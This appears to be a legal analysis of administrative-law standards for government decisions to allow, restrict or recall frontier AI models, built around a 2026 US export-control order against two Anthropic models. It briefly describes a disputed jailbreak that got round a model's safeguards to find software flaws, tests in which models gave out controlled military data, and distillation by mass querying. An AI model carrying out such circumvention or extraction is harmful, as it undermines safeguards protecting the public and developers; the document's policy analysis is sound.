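# Administrative law as a justification for regulators' decisions on releasing frontier AI models

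## What regulators decide about AI models, and the standards they must meet

Administrative law governs what public bodies may decide, how they must decide it, and when a court may overturn the decision. It developed around ordinary matters such as planning permission, pensions, broadcasting licences and the approval of medicines. In the past few years, governments have begun to use public power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains and tests such a model, then either sells access to it over the internet or publishes it for anyone to download.

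A public body makes an authorisation decision when it allows, sets conditions on, delays, refuses or withdraws the release of a frontier AI model. The decision may cost a company a great deal of money, or prevent an attack on a bank or a hospital, and officials will usually have to make it on inconclusive evidence. Courts have long experience of reviewing such decisions without taking over the officials' job. They ask whether the decision was lawful, fairly made, reasoned and (in some countries) proportionate. It is harder to determine whether a decision that meets these standards is also justified.

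### The forms of an authorisation decision

The most demanding form is a licence before release, where the developer must apply and wait for the regulator's approval. China comes closest to this. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that every public-facing AI service there must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before deployment, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing as an option for governments generally, along with a lighter option in which a supervisory authority finds and punishes companies that break safety standards. It also describes a middle course between unrestricted deployment and none at all, in which a model is released on conditions, such as further training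 to make it less likely to follow risky instructions.

In a voluntary pre-release review, the developer gives government testers access to the model but remains legally free to release it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It set up such a review, with up to 30 days of government access before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing.

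There is some reason to doubt that the government's review of models is voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners and said the US government had asked it to do so. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as licensing in practice. The Center is an advocacy think tank critical of this administration, but OpenAI's own announcement confirms the request. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm writing for business clients, has a similar doubt because it sees a risk of sudden export controls for a developer that declines the review. This also matters in court, because a judge has much less to examine when a company agrees to a request than when a regulator refuses to allow a release.

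A regulator can also recall a model after release. The June 2026 export-control order had the effect of a recall. The US Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Recalling a model hurts more people than refusing its release, because customers have by then built it into their work. Recall also depends on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), a regulator can stop further distribution but cannot get the copies back.

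Two proposals would divide the decision differently. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes a national register. Developers would disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks to the government in confidence, but the model would not have to meet a standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so officials could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. Anthropic's draft federal bill would give the decision to stop a model to a court, whereas courts normally review decisions that officials have already made. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, do over $1 billion of damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people.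 The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

### When the regulator does nothing

Where a developer needs a licence, a regulator's inaction keeps the model off the market. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, a developer needs no general permission to release a model, so an official who does not act on a worrying test result has in effect allowed the release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports Congressman Don Beyer's similar complaint that companies may still release powerful models under the June order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the review does not cover major developers that decline to take part.

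Courts are much more willing to review agency action than inaction. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them, lets a court compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. But the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that this applies only to a discrete step that the agency has a legal duty to take. No federal statute requires any agency to decide whether a frontier model may be released, so courts cannot compel such a decision. A hospital that fears a cyberattack therefore usually has no decision to challenge, unlike a developer whose model the government blocks.

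This gives a regulator who dislikes litigation a reason not to act. But regulators don't always lean that way. Critics of medicines agencies have long accused them of the opposite bias, arguing that the public blames an agency for approving a harmful drug but rarely hears about patients who died waiting for a good one. How AI regulators lean will probably depend on whether they fear a lawsuit or a disaster more.

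### Who can stop or clear a model today

The American position has shifted often, but none of the measures described here gives the government a veto over the release of a model. Officials finished the framework for voluntary review in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year,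 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The binding law on releases has also changed little since the summer. The Commerce Department announced an export rule on 15 November, but it covers remote use of chips and servers, not the release of models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Several bills in Congress would require evaluations before deployment or create a power to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's survey of American requirements, *United States* (2026). One of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

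The states have gone further, mostly on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York rules that, from 1 January 2027, require large developers to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. California already has comparable duties, but allows 15 days to report. Illinois follows in 2027 and, by Tam's account, adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that California's government also put forward recommendations on 18 November, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies, but these are not law.

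The table's entries for China and the EU are based on the comparison that Graylin and Rosenwasser published on 1 July and on the text of the EU's AI Act. The Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Britain has no statute on frontier models.

| Place | Who can act | Power | Binding on the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | National Security Agency and other agencies | Review of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409 | No |
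| US, federal | Commerce Department | Licence requirement for foreign access, under export-control law | Yes |
| US, states | California now; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents; no clearance before release | Yes, as to disclosure |
| EU | European Commission | AI Act: can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model; no licence before release | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
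| UK | AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement with developers; no power to stop a release | No |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment and filing before public deployment; can fine or suspend | Yes |

The export power is the only American federal power in the table that binds a developer, but Congress wrote it to control what leaves the country, not to decide which models are safe enough for the public.

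### The three standards

The best-known short statement of what courts require comes from the British case *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service* (1985), in which Lord Diplock grouped the grounds for striking down an official decision as illegality, procedural impropriety and irrationality. The unions had sued after Margaret Thatcher, as Minister for the Civil Service, barred staff at GCHQ, the government's signals intelligence agency, from belonging to national trade unions. She imposed the ban in December 1983 without consultation.

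Illegality means that the decision-maker misread the law or had no power to act. The starting point is the regulator's mandate, the statutory text that sets its task and powers. A decision outside the mandate is *ultra vires*, beyond the regulator's legal power, and so invalid. An agency whose statute covers only exports cannot use it to stop a company from selling a model to American citizens within the United States, however dangerous the model is.

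Procedural impropriety covers failure to follow the steps a statute requires and failure to act fairly. Procedural fairness requires notice of the case, a chance to answer it and an unbiased decision-maker. If a regulator refused a release because of a test report the developer had never seen, its decision would be open to challenge on this ground unless it had a good reason for secrecy.

The irrationality standard is easy for regulators to meet. Lord Diplock described an irrational decision as one so unreasonable that no sensible person who had thought about the question could have reached it. A regulator might fail this standard if it cleared one model and refused another on the same day, with the same test results and safeguards, and could give no reason for the difference. It would not fail merely for being more cautious than the judge would have been, because in reasonableness review,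 as lawyers call this check, courts ask only whether a decision has rational support.

The unions lost. The judges accepted that fairness would normally have entitled the staff to consultation, but they also accepted the government's view that consultation would have risked disruption at GCHQ and so endangered national security. This is deference, the weight a court gives to a public body's own judgement of law, fact or risk. A government that restricts a model because of its hacking abilities will ask the courts for a lot of deference.

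American law has close equivalents in section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. A court must set aside agency action that exceeds statutory authority, skips a procedure required by law, or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The last ground sounds like Lord Diplock's irrationality, but American judges apply it more strictly. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags, partly because the agency had not considered keeping a requirement for airbags alone. Flawed reasoning was enough to defeat the decision, without proof that the outcome was absurd. However, Congress has exempted export-control functions from section 706, so the ordinary test does not apply to the one federal power that binds frontier developers, although a company can still bring constitutional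 claims.

EU courts also annul decisions for lack of competence or for breach of an essential procedural requirement. European law differs most clearly in its general duty to give reasons and its general principle of proportionality. Under the first, decision-makers must state their grounds well enough for people to understand and challenge the decision. English common law has no duty that broad, though statutes and fairness often require reasons in particular cases. Proportionality requires a measure to serve a proper aim, be effective, restrict no more than needed, and have benefits that justify its burdens. English judges apply that test mainly where human rights are at stake, and American administrative law has no general version of it.

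If blocking one class of hacking requests would have dealt with the danger, a US court could uphold a regulator's refusal to allow a model's release at all, while an EU court could strike it down. The difference is limited, though, because a US agency that never considered that obvious alternative might lose under *State Farm*, and EU judges tend to defer on technical assessments unless they find a manifest error.

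### Legality, moral right and public acceptance

People who call a regulator's decision about an AI model "legitimate" may mean that it is legally valid, that the regulator had the moral right to make it, or that the public accepts it. In this report, "legitimacy" means a body's moral right to decide for others, and the other two are called legal validity and public acceptance. A decision can have one of these without another. For example, the public may welcome a popular minister's recall of a model they hate, even if the minister had no legal power to order it, and they may be angered by a decision that was lawful and fair.

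A single Center for American Progress article uses all of these senses of legitimacy. Its complaint that Congress gave no explicit authority concerns validity, its objection to any president having sole control over releases concerns moral right, and its remark that a secret framework reassures neither the public nor allies concerns acceptance. It also concedes that the measures against Mythos "may have been legitimate", but it is hard to tell in which sense. Evidence of legitimacy in one sense does not establish it in another. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll shows how much people care, but not whom they would trust with the decision, let alone who has a right to make it. Similarly, the 700 Chinese filings are evidence of compliance but of little else.

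There is a decent case that meeting the legal standards gives a regulator the moral right to decide, at least where an elected legislature wrote the mandate. The regulator acts on a task set by voters' representatives, hears the people it affects, and has to explain itself to a judge. But the legal tests all take the mandate as given. If a statute requires only that models be "safe", two careful regulators could read the same test results, hear the same developer and write equally good reasons, yet one could clear the model and the other refuse it. A court might well uphold both decisions. One can argue either that the legislature meant to leave that choice to the regulator, or that it never made the choice on which the regulator's claim to obedience rests.

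## Finding a legal power for the decision

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, however good its aims. In *Attorney-General v Fulham Corporation* (1921), an English court stopped a London council from running a laundry. Parliament had allowed councils to provide wash-houses, where people could wash their own clothes, but Fulham's staff were doing the washing for them. Residents may well have preferred the laundry, but the council had no power to run it, so it had acted *ultra vires*.

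A regulator that wants to block or recall a frontier model can check its own position in five steps, and a judge reviewing the decision will cover much the same ground:

1. Name the provision that gives the power.
2. Test whether the thing being regulated falls within the provision's words.
3. Check that the agency has met every precondition.
4. Compare how far the power reaches with how far the order reaches.
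5. Ask whether the agency is using the power for the purpose the legislature had in mind.

The June 2026 export-control order is a hard test of all five because the Commerce Department took a power written for goods and know-how leaving the country and applied it to a service people use over the internet.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse, and released Mythos 5 to fewer customers with some of those safeguards lifted.

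Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter required a licence to send the models out of the United States, move them between or within foreign countries, or release them to foreign persons on American soil, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide within hours.

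The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In this account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had broken through Fable's safeguards, and Sacks said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and Anthropic refused.

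Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described something much milder. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. According to the company, the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would.

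Commerce did not publish its evidence with the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that another part of the department handled this work, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders therefore have accounts from two interested parties and little evidence for choosing between them.

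On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Press reports and lawyers call the listed organisations "trusted partners".

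He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on future releases, and that Commerce could reimpose the licence if the company broke them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with new filters. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, these blocked more cybersecurity requests and temporarily sent some ordinary coding work to an older model. The filters might show that the original safeguards had a gap, or only that Anthropic was willing to accept these drawbacks to get its product back.

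### Two provisions and a private letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, with immediate effect. This lets the department skip the usual process of publishing a proposed rule and taking comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before a wider public rule. It describes the breadth of the Anthropic letter as unprecedented.

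The letter cited two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations that the bureau runs under the Act, deals with foreign military intelligence. Both expressly allow the government to impose a licence requirement by notifying a single company. The difficulty therefore lies in what the letter covered rather than in the use of a private letter.

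No other power fits much better. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but notes that the sanctions statute protects "informational materials" and that the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a holding category for newly sensitive items. This would give every developer the same rule, but it would not settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

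### Whether a model is "technology" and an answer is a "release"

The Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item, and the regulations say "required" instead of "necessary". A model's weights fit this definition quite well, since nobody can run the model without them, and Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export control. But a hosted model's weights stay on the servers, so customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would have applied to some of Anthropic's foreign engineers and almost nobody else.

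The government's earlier rule took this narrower approach. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list, with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. The June letter did not rely on the rule, and it did not identify any controlled item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. Mayer Brown points out that the definition calls for such an item.

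Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. According to Harvard Law Review, a chat with Fable probably isn't a release, because the user only gets an answer to a prompt and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

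The government has a stronger legal case if it focuses on the model's answers. Suppose Fable gives a user in another country working code for breaking into a power company's network. That code may be controlled information, and the user has clearly received it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers such answers, whether a person or a model wrote them. It treats the company that runs the model and decides who may use it as the exporter, and argues that a user tricking the model would not automatically excuse the company from civil liability.

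The article also reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled military data in at least one category, and the testers did not need a jailbreak. However, the tests concerned the State Department's list of weapons rather than the Commerce rules used against Anthropic, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. If every tested model gave out controlled information, the theory also supports rules for all frontier models and does not explain why the government sent a letter to one company.

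In the June order, Commerce required a licence for the models themselves rather than for a category of dangerous answers. Rozenshtein explains that, to justify this, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so only a ban on all foreign use would work. That argument has some force if Sacks was right about the jailbreak, but very little if a tester merely got Fable to find bugs that GPT-5.5 could also find.

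Distillation gives the government another argument. A rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, so access gradually gives away part of what the weights contain. Anthropic has itself complained of foreign laboratories doing this. Harvard Law Review answers the argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled code, yet the regulations exclude compiled code from deemed exports. It would be odd to treat the remote possibility of copying a model more strictly. I would add that the order forbade even a single question, although distillation needs a great many.

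The bureau's own past practice, however, counts against the order. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 are still on its website, and companies have relied on them widely. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau has consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's reading helps it most when the agency has held it consistently.

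Congress has also acted as if the bureau lacked this power. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access as well as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports. A bill that has passed one chamber is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes act only to remove a doubt. But in August a lawyer at Baker McKenzie said it was "widely acknowledged" that Commerce could not enforce a rule on remote access, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

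The department's November rule on remote computing avoids the difficulty by licensing hardware rather than the rental of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips on their way to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. This choice suggests that officials doubt they can license access directly, although they may simply have found chips easier to police.

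### The missing identification

Even if a hosted model is technology and an answer is a release, subsection (b)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* lets Commerce control only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under subsection (a), several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it spreading. The process must also include a period for public notice and comment.

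Kessler told the House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none, because "is informed" letters do not follow the same procedure as licence applications. This defence is reasonable under the military-intelligence provision, whose text mentions no such process. It does not answer the objection under § 4817, where the departments take part earlier, in deciding which technologies Commerce may control at all. Four House members, two from each party, asked about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), although their letter cites the wrong paragraph for the requirement.

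The government could argue that the words "interim controls" let Commerce act without a comment period, since Congress evidently wanted it to be able to act quickly and a comment period before every urgent letter would defeat that purpose. The sentence does not quite support this, because it lists interim controls as one way of controlling technology that the departments have identified. Commerce can therefore skip writing a full regulation, but not the identification. The government might also argue that AI was identified long ago, because in 2018 the bureau invited comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI and machine learning. But "AI" is a category broad enough to include spam filters, and listing it as a candidate is not a finding.

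Two smaller requirements in the same section also cause problems. In setting the level of control, Commerce must consider the technology's likely users and the countries to which exports are already restricted. There is little sign that it did so, since the same rule applies to Canada and North Korea. The section also forbids Commerce to control anything covered by the exemptions in the sanctions statute, one of which protects informational materials. Harvard Law Review describes that exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack, but § 4817(b)(4) applies it to controls made under this section. Whether a model's answers are informational materials is an open question. A customer, Legion LegalTech, raised it in a lawsuit on 23 June.

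### From military intelligence to every foreign national

The military-intelligence provision has fewer preconditions, and parts of it favor the government. It applies to any item subject to the regulations, so Commerce did not have to put Fable on a control list first. It also requires only an "unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use, not proof of actual misuse. Mayer Brown accepts that the two models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services.

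The provision covers a much narrower set of users and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with countries on two further lists. An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. An end use is work on weapons and other listed military items in support of such an organisation. A criminal gang that used Fable to rob a bank would fall outside both definitions. The bureau may require a licence for "specific exports" that risk reaching such an end user or supporting such an end use.

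The June order covered every foreign national. Anthropic needed a licence even to let Fable explain a drug interaction to a Canadian nurse, and under this provision the bureau reviews licence applications with a presumption of refusal. To defend that reach, Commerce would have to rely on the word "diversion" and argue that the GRU could gain access through any foreign account, because Anthropic cannot tell who is typing and a Russian officer can pose as a Canadian nurse.

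This is a serious argument, but if the risk was that nobody could verify users' identities, a rule based on nationality was a strange way to deal with it. The order left Americans free to use the models, and a Russian officer can pose as an American just as easily. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company had hired and could identify. Commerce exempted those engineers for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

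A court could uphold only part of what Commerce did, such as the licence requirement for giving the weights to a listed military intelligence service, and strike down the rest. That requirement alone would have left nearly all of Fable's customers unaffected. Urgency can justify skipping a consultation, but it does not extend Commerce's power to countries that the rules do not list. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts are also reluctant to read general wording as granting powers of great economic importance.

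### What the power was for

An agency can misuse a statutory power even when it stays within the statute's words. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords held that a minister must use a discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act that conferred it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) gives the purpose of the military-intelligence controls, explaining that the 2018 Act directs the President to control certain activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services.

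According to Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, and turned to export control only when the company refused. That sounds more like a product recall than an attempt to keep technology from foreign spies. Lutnick's announcement of 30 June said that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order, which is supposed to be voluntary.

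The government can fairly reply that the two aims overlap. A model that helps anyone break into computer systems also helps foreign armies, and an official who wants to prevent both has not acted improperly by citing only one. American judges seldom question whether a stated reason is the real one without strong evidence that it was a pretext.

Officials probably wanted a general power to hold back dangerous models, did not have one, and used what was available. Some observers instead suspected hostility to Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, but Hegseth did not sign it, and his reaction is poor evidence of Lutnick's reasons. Rozenshtein also mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Those reports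 would be better evidence of hostility, but within two weeks the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

### China's filing requirement

In China, it is unclear whether an agency has turned a duty to register into a licensing requirement. The Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued rules on generative AI in 2023. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under earlier rules from 2021. The 2021 rules give providers ten working days after starting a service to file, so the filing duty as written only requires them to notify the authorities of a service that is already running.

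In practice, however, companies complete both steps before they launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that products must display their filing numbers and that the agency can blacklist providers. If officials can block a launch by refusing a company's filing because they dislike the model's answers, the company in effect needs a licence.

The label matters because China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 limits who may create a licence. National legislation and the State Council (China's cabinet) can create one, and local authorities have some narrower powers to do so. A ministry's rules can only add detail to a licence that a higher authority has created. The Cyberspace Administration can answer that a filing is a record rather than a permission, and that its security assessments rest on national statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. The 2023 rules are worded to fit that answer, since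 they mention licences only where other laws require them.

The answer is convincing only if officials accept every complete filing. The published total of more than 700 completed filings does not settle this, because it excludes models that officials turned away or kept waiting. Chinese courts cannot annul a ministry's rules. They may decline to apply a rule that conflicts with higher law, but a developer that will need the agency's cooperation for its next model has little reason to ask them to do so.

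## When the statute does not say how safe is safe enough

Congress could fix most of the defects of the June order with one sentence, such as "The Commerce Secretary may refuse to license any frontier model whose release would be against the public interest." The five steps would then go quickly, because the provision would be easy to find, cover models by name, have no preconditions and reach every release, and its purpose would be as broad as its wording. A court could still strike down a refusal that the Secretary made in exchange for a bribe. But almost any reason an official would put in writing relates to the public interest, so a check for lawfulness would rule out very few refusals.

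A mandate to prevent "unreasonable risk" is only a little narrower. The regulator must point to a risk, but every frontier model carries some, and the regulator still decides how much is too much. California legislators passed such a mandate for AI in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined the harm with some care (for example, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure) but gave no figure for the risk.

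Legislatures have decent reasons for writing vague statutes. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, builds on the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's argument that complex subjects push legislatures towards broad and vague grants of power, while the need for judicial review pushes them towards narrower and clearer ones. Precise rules also go out of date. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives the example of a programme to bring telephone service to everyone, which would have become obsolete long ago if Congress had defined the service as a landline in every home. A less flattering reason is that legislators may want someone else to take the blame when a decision goes wrong.

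Judges can narrow a broad mandate in several ways and, very rarely, they strike one down. Most of these methods limit who may decide, or on what subjects, but do not settle how much risk is acceptable.

### Guidance from Congress

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the courts have long held that Congress may not give it away. The usual test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust import duties to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs, and President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound. An importer sued and lost because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow. Production costs are hard to measure, but a judge could tell from the statute that they were what the President had to compare.

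Later statutes passed the test with much less. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health. Ozone may do some harm at any concentration, and the appeals court had objected that the agency could pick any level between zero and just below that of London's killer fog. But a statute need not contain a fixed criterion for "how much of a regulated harm is too much", according to the official summary that Chan Robles reproduces. Congress may therefore tell an agency to license safe AI models without saying how safe they must be.

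According to the summary, an agency cannot make an unlawful delegation lawful by choosing a narrower reading of its own powers. If an AI statute gave the regulator no guidance at all, publishing a risk limit would not make the delegation lawful, although published limits have other uses.

*Whitman* also shows that a statute's wording can determine which effects a regulator may consider. The agency could not consider the cost of cleaner air because the provision referred only to health. By the same reasoning, a regulator required to license only models that are "safe for the public" might have to ignore the medical research that a model would speed up. The word "unreasonable" seems to invite a comparison of risks with benefits, but Congress has not always used it that way. Its 1976 statute on toxic chemicals required the agency to weigh costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable,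 but a 2016 amendment prohibited the agency from considering them.

In *Consumers' Research*, a campaign group challenged the payments that telephone companies make towards services for poor and rural customers. The rate was 25.2% of the relevant revenue in early 2022. Congress had set no rate or cap and required only a "sufficient" amount. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six to three. The majority reasoned that a sufficient amount is neither too little nor too much, and that the statute specified whom the money must help and which services it may pay for. The Court counted only two statutes that had ever failed the test, both in 1935. One let the President ban the transport of petroleum products without giving him any criterion for doing so, and the other let him approve codes of competition for whole industries.

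Justice Kagan's majority opinion also explains why "public interest" mandates have survived. Judges read the phrase in light of the rest of the statute, so it does not mean the general welfare. If the other sections of an AI licensing act all dealt with cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control, a court would probably hold that the regulator could not refuse a model because it threatened translators' jobs. The surrounding sections would limit the subjects the regulator may consider, but they would not establish whether a 1 in 200 chance of a serious cyberattack is acceptable.

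A list of criteria in the statute helps more. The dissenting justices in *Consumers' Research* argued that the agency could trade its criteria off against one another, for instance by funding a service that was essential to education but used by few households. The majority read the criteria as separate requirements. Under the majority's reading, if an AI statute required a model to have tested safeguards, a shutdown plan and an identified person responsible for it, a regulator could not waive the shutdown plan for a model with excellent safeguards.

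A law that set only a public-interest standard for licensing frontier models would still run some risk in court. The 2025 majority repeated that Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a technical matter such as defining a country grain elevator. Commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that Justice Kavanaugh stressed this point in a separate opinion, and suggests that lower courts may develop it. Justice Thomas, one of the three dissenters in 2025, had gone further in *Whitman*. As Casebriefs quotes him, he thought a decision could be too significant for Congress to delegate even with an intelligible principle. But the Court has not struck down a statute on this ground for over ninety years, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the argument.

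### The benzene case

One American case deals directly with the amount of risk. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA's policy was to assume that a substance known to cause cancer had no safe level unless industry could prove otherwise, and to push exposure as low as was feasible.

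The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The leading opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, represented the views of only four justices. They held that a workplace can be "safe" without being risk-free, so OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could act. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer clearly would not be significant, they wrote. But a reasonable person might well take steps against a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal.

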